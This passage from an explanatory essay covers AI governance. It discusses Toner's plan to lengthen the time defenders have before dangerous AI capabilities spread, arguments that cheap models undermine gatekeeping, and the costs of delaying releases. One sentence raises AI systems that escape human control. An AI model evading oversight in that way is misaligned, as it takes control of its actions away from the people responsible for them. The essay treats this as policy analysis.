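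Four to seven months is little time for governments to respond. California reviews its definitions only once a year, so an ability could appear and spread between two reviews. Defenders also have little time, because they take much longer to fix flaws than to find them.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Researchers can also get better at predicting abilities, so that preparation starts sooner. In biology, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

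Toner doesn't expect the strategy to work in every case. It could fail if progress is too fast, if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Will AI become too cheap to control?

A more pessimistic view is that AI will soon be so cheap that no company can act as a gatekeeper. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), published by Vox in July and available through ChinaTechNews, makes a similar argument. Investors had expected the huge cost of frontier models to protect the leading American developers from competition. Then, within two months, Chinese companies released three models that were nearly as capable and much cheaper. The article argues that if cheaper rivals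 can keep catching up, any single company will struggle to keep the technology, or the profits, to itself.

This is a serious problem for policies that depend on a few rich companies, because a developer can refuse customers, monitor their use and pay for safety tests only while people need its model. A developer with thin profits may also spend less on safety.

Some security agencies seem to have reached a similar conclusion about hacking. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict AI hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Even a closed model can reach unintended users. Just Security reports that at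 least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

The Vox argument is weaker for the most advanced models, because the best downloadable models still score well below the leading closed ones on newer and harder tests. Gatekeepers therefore control the newest abilities for months rather than years. That is long enough for Toner's plan if defenders use the time well.

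Delaying a release to give defenders more time is expensive for the developer. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a developer earns high margins on a model only until competitors catch up, so every week of government delay shortens that period. The 19 days that Fable 5 spent offline used up 9 to 16% of a lead of four to seven months. Better forecasts would give defenders extra time without delaying the release, since they could start preparing while the developer was still training the model.
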